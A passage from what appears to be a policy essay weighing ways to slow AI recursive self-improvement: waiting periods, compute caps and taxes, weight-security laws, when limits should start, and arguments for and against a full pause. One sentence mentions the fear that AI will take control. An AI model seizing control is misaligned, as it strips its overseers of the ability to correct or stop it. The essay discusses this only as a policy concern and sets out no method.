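| Safety case | Assessors' estimates of risk | All frontier companies, for evidence and delays | Very easy, because nobody has a proven method | Opponents of new limits |

A waiting period comes closest to the bargain without needing a trigger. It holds research back only a little if progress is slow, and more if each new model greatly speeds up research, so nobody has to declare that an intelligence explosion has begun. It still needs auditors, and the halt camp has good reason to think 60 to 90 days is too short. A law could start with a short wait and lengthen it if two independent measures showed faster progress, so sceptics would face the longer wait only if their forecast of slow progress was wrong.

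Sceptics are less likely to accept a compute cap if it starts at once, but it could wait for the same measurements. Meanwhile, companies could publish verified compute shares, which would help detect a take-off whatever the limit was. A tax on research compute would probably meet less resistance than the tax ITIF attacks, because it would not raise the price of using finished models, though ITIF's argument about investment moving abroad would still apply.

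Another possible threshold is security against the theft of model weights, which several camps might accept for different reasons. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government can steal weights from US companies, and perhaps already does. He suggests a law that would make companies prevent this before they train more powerful models. People who doubt recursive self-improvement but worry about China would benefit from the law even if the automation of AI research stalled, while those worried about recursive self-improvement would get a safety requirement that applies before further training. But the Institute for Progress thinks no AI company can currently stop well-resourced state hackers. A strict version of the law would therefore halt frontier training as soon as it took effect, so Congress would have to phase it in.

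### When to start

The AI Futures Project's members agree on strict limits from about the Automated Coder milestone, but not on whether to start earlier. An earlier start would add more time before the milestone and less after it. Someone who mainly fears breaches like the one at Hugging Face has a reason to start now, since today's models can already cause them, while someone who mainly fears that AI will take control would rather save the time for stronger models.

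An early start may also use up the US lead. If the United States could delay for eight months in total before losing its lead, and used five of them before the milestone, three would remain for the period when supporters most want to slow down. The AI Futures Project points out that better security in the meantime could offset this by leaving China less to steal.

The main argument for acting early is that a government that waits may lose its chance to set limits at all. Early limits would also set a precedent that makes strict ones easier to introduce later. Calero adds that people may accept a weak limit more easily than a strict one, and that the government could tighten it as evidence came in. But he also gives the opposing argument, that a government should not build this power until it clearly needs it.

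Calero objects to a full pause because nobody knows exactly when the critical window for preparation will open, and a pause that comes too early stops people from learning more about the danger. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a pause, making it cheaper to reach the forbidden level, so more companies and countries could break the limit the longer it lasted. He would rather let capabilities rise slowly under a limit that officials can adjust.

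He allows four exceptions. A pause could be right if harm appears very suddenly as models improve, if preparation is almost as useful early as late, if no warning signs exist, or if preparation takes so long that only a full stop leaves enough time. The AI Futures Project's case rests mainly on the last exception, since Lifland expects preparation to take many years, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. Quick progress in alignment research over the next year would give Lifland less reason to want a pause, and a lack of it would give Amodei less reason to oppose one.

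Politicians may not wait for that evidence. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the midterm elections, Leicht predicted that members of both parties would enter 2027 feeling they had to act on AI. He thinks that without a better plan they could shut down a company or two, ban the release of new models, or tell chief executives that RSI is now illegal. Wiblin expects Congress to begin with measures that might survive a veto, such as better security, whistleblower protection and incident reports. These would help detect a take-off but not slow one. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a binding federal limit would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder run from 2027 to 2030, and most of that period will have passed by the time he leaves office.
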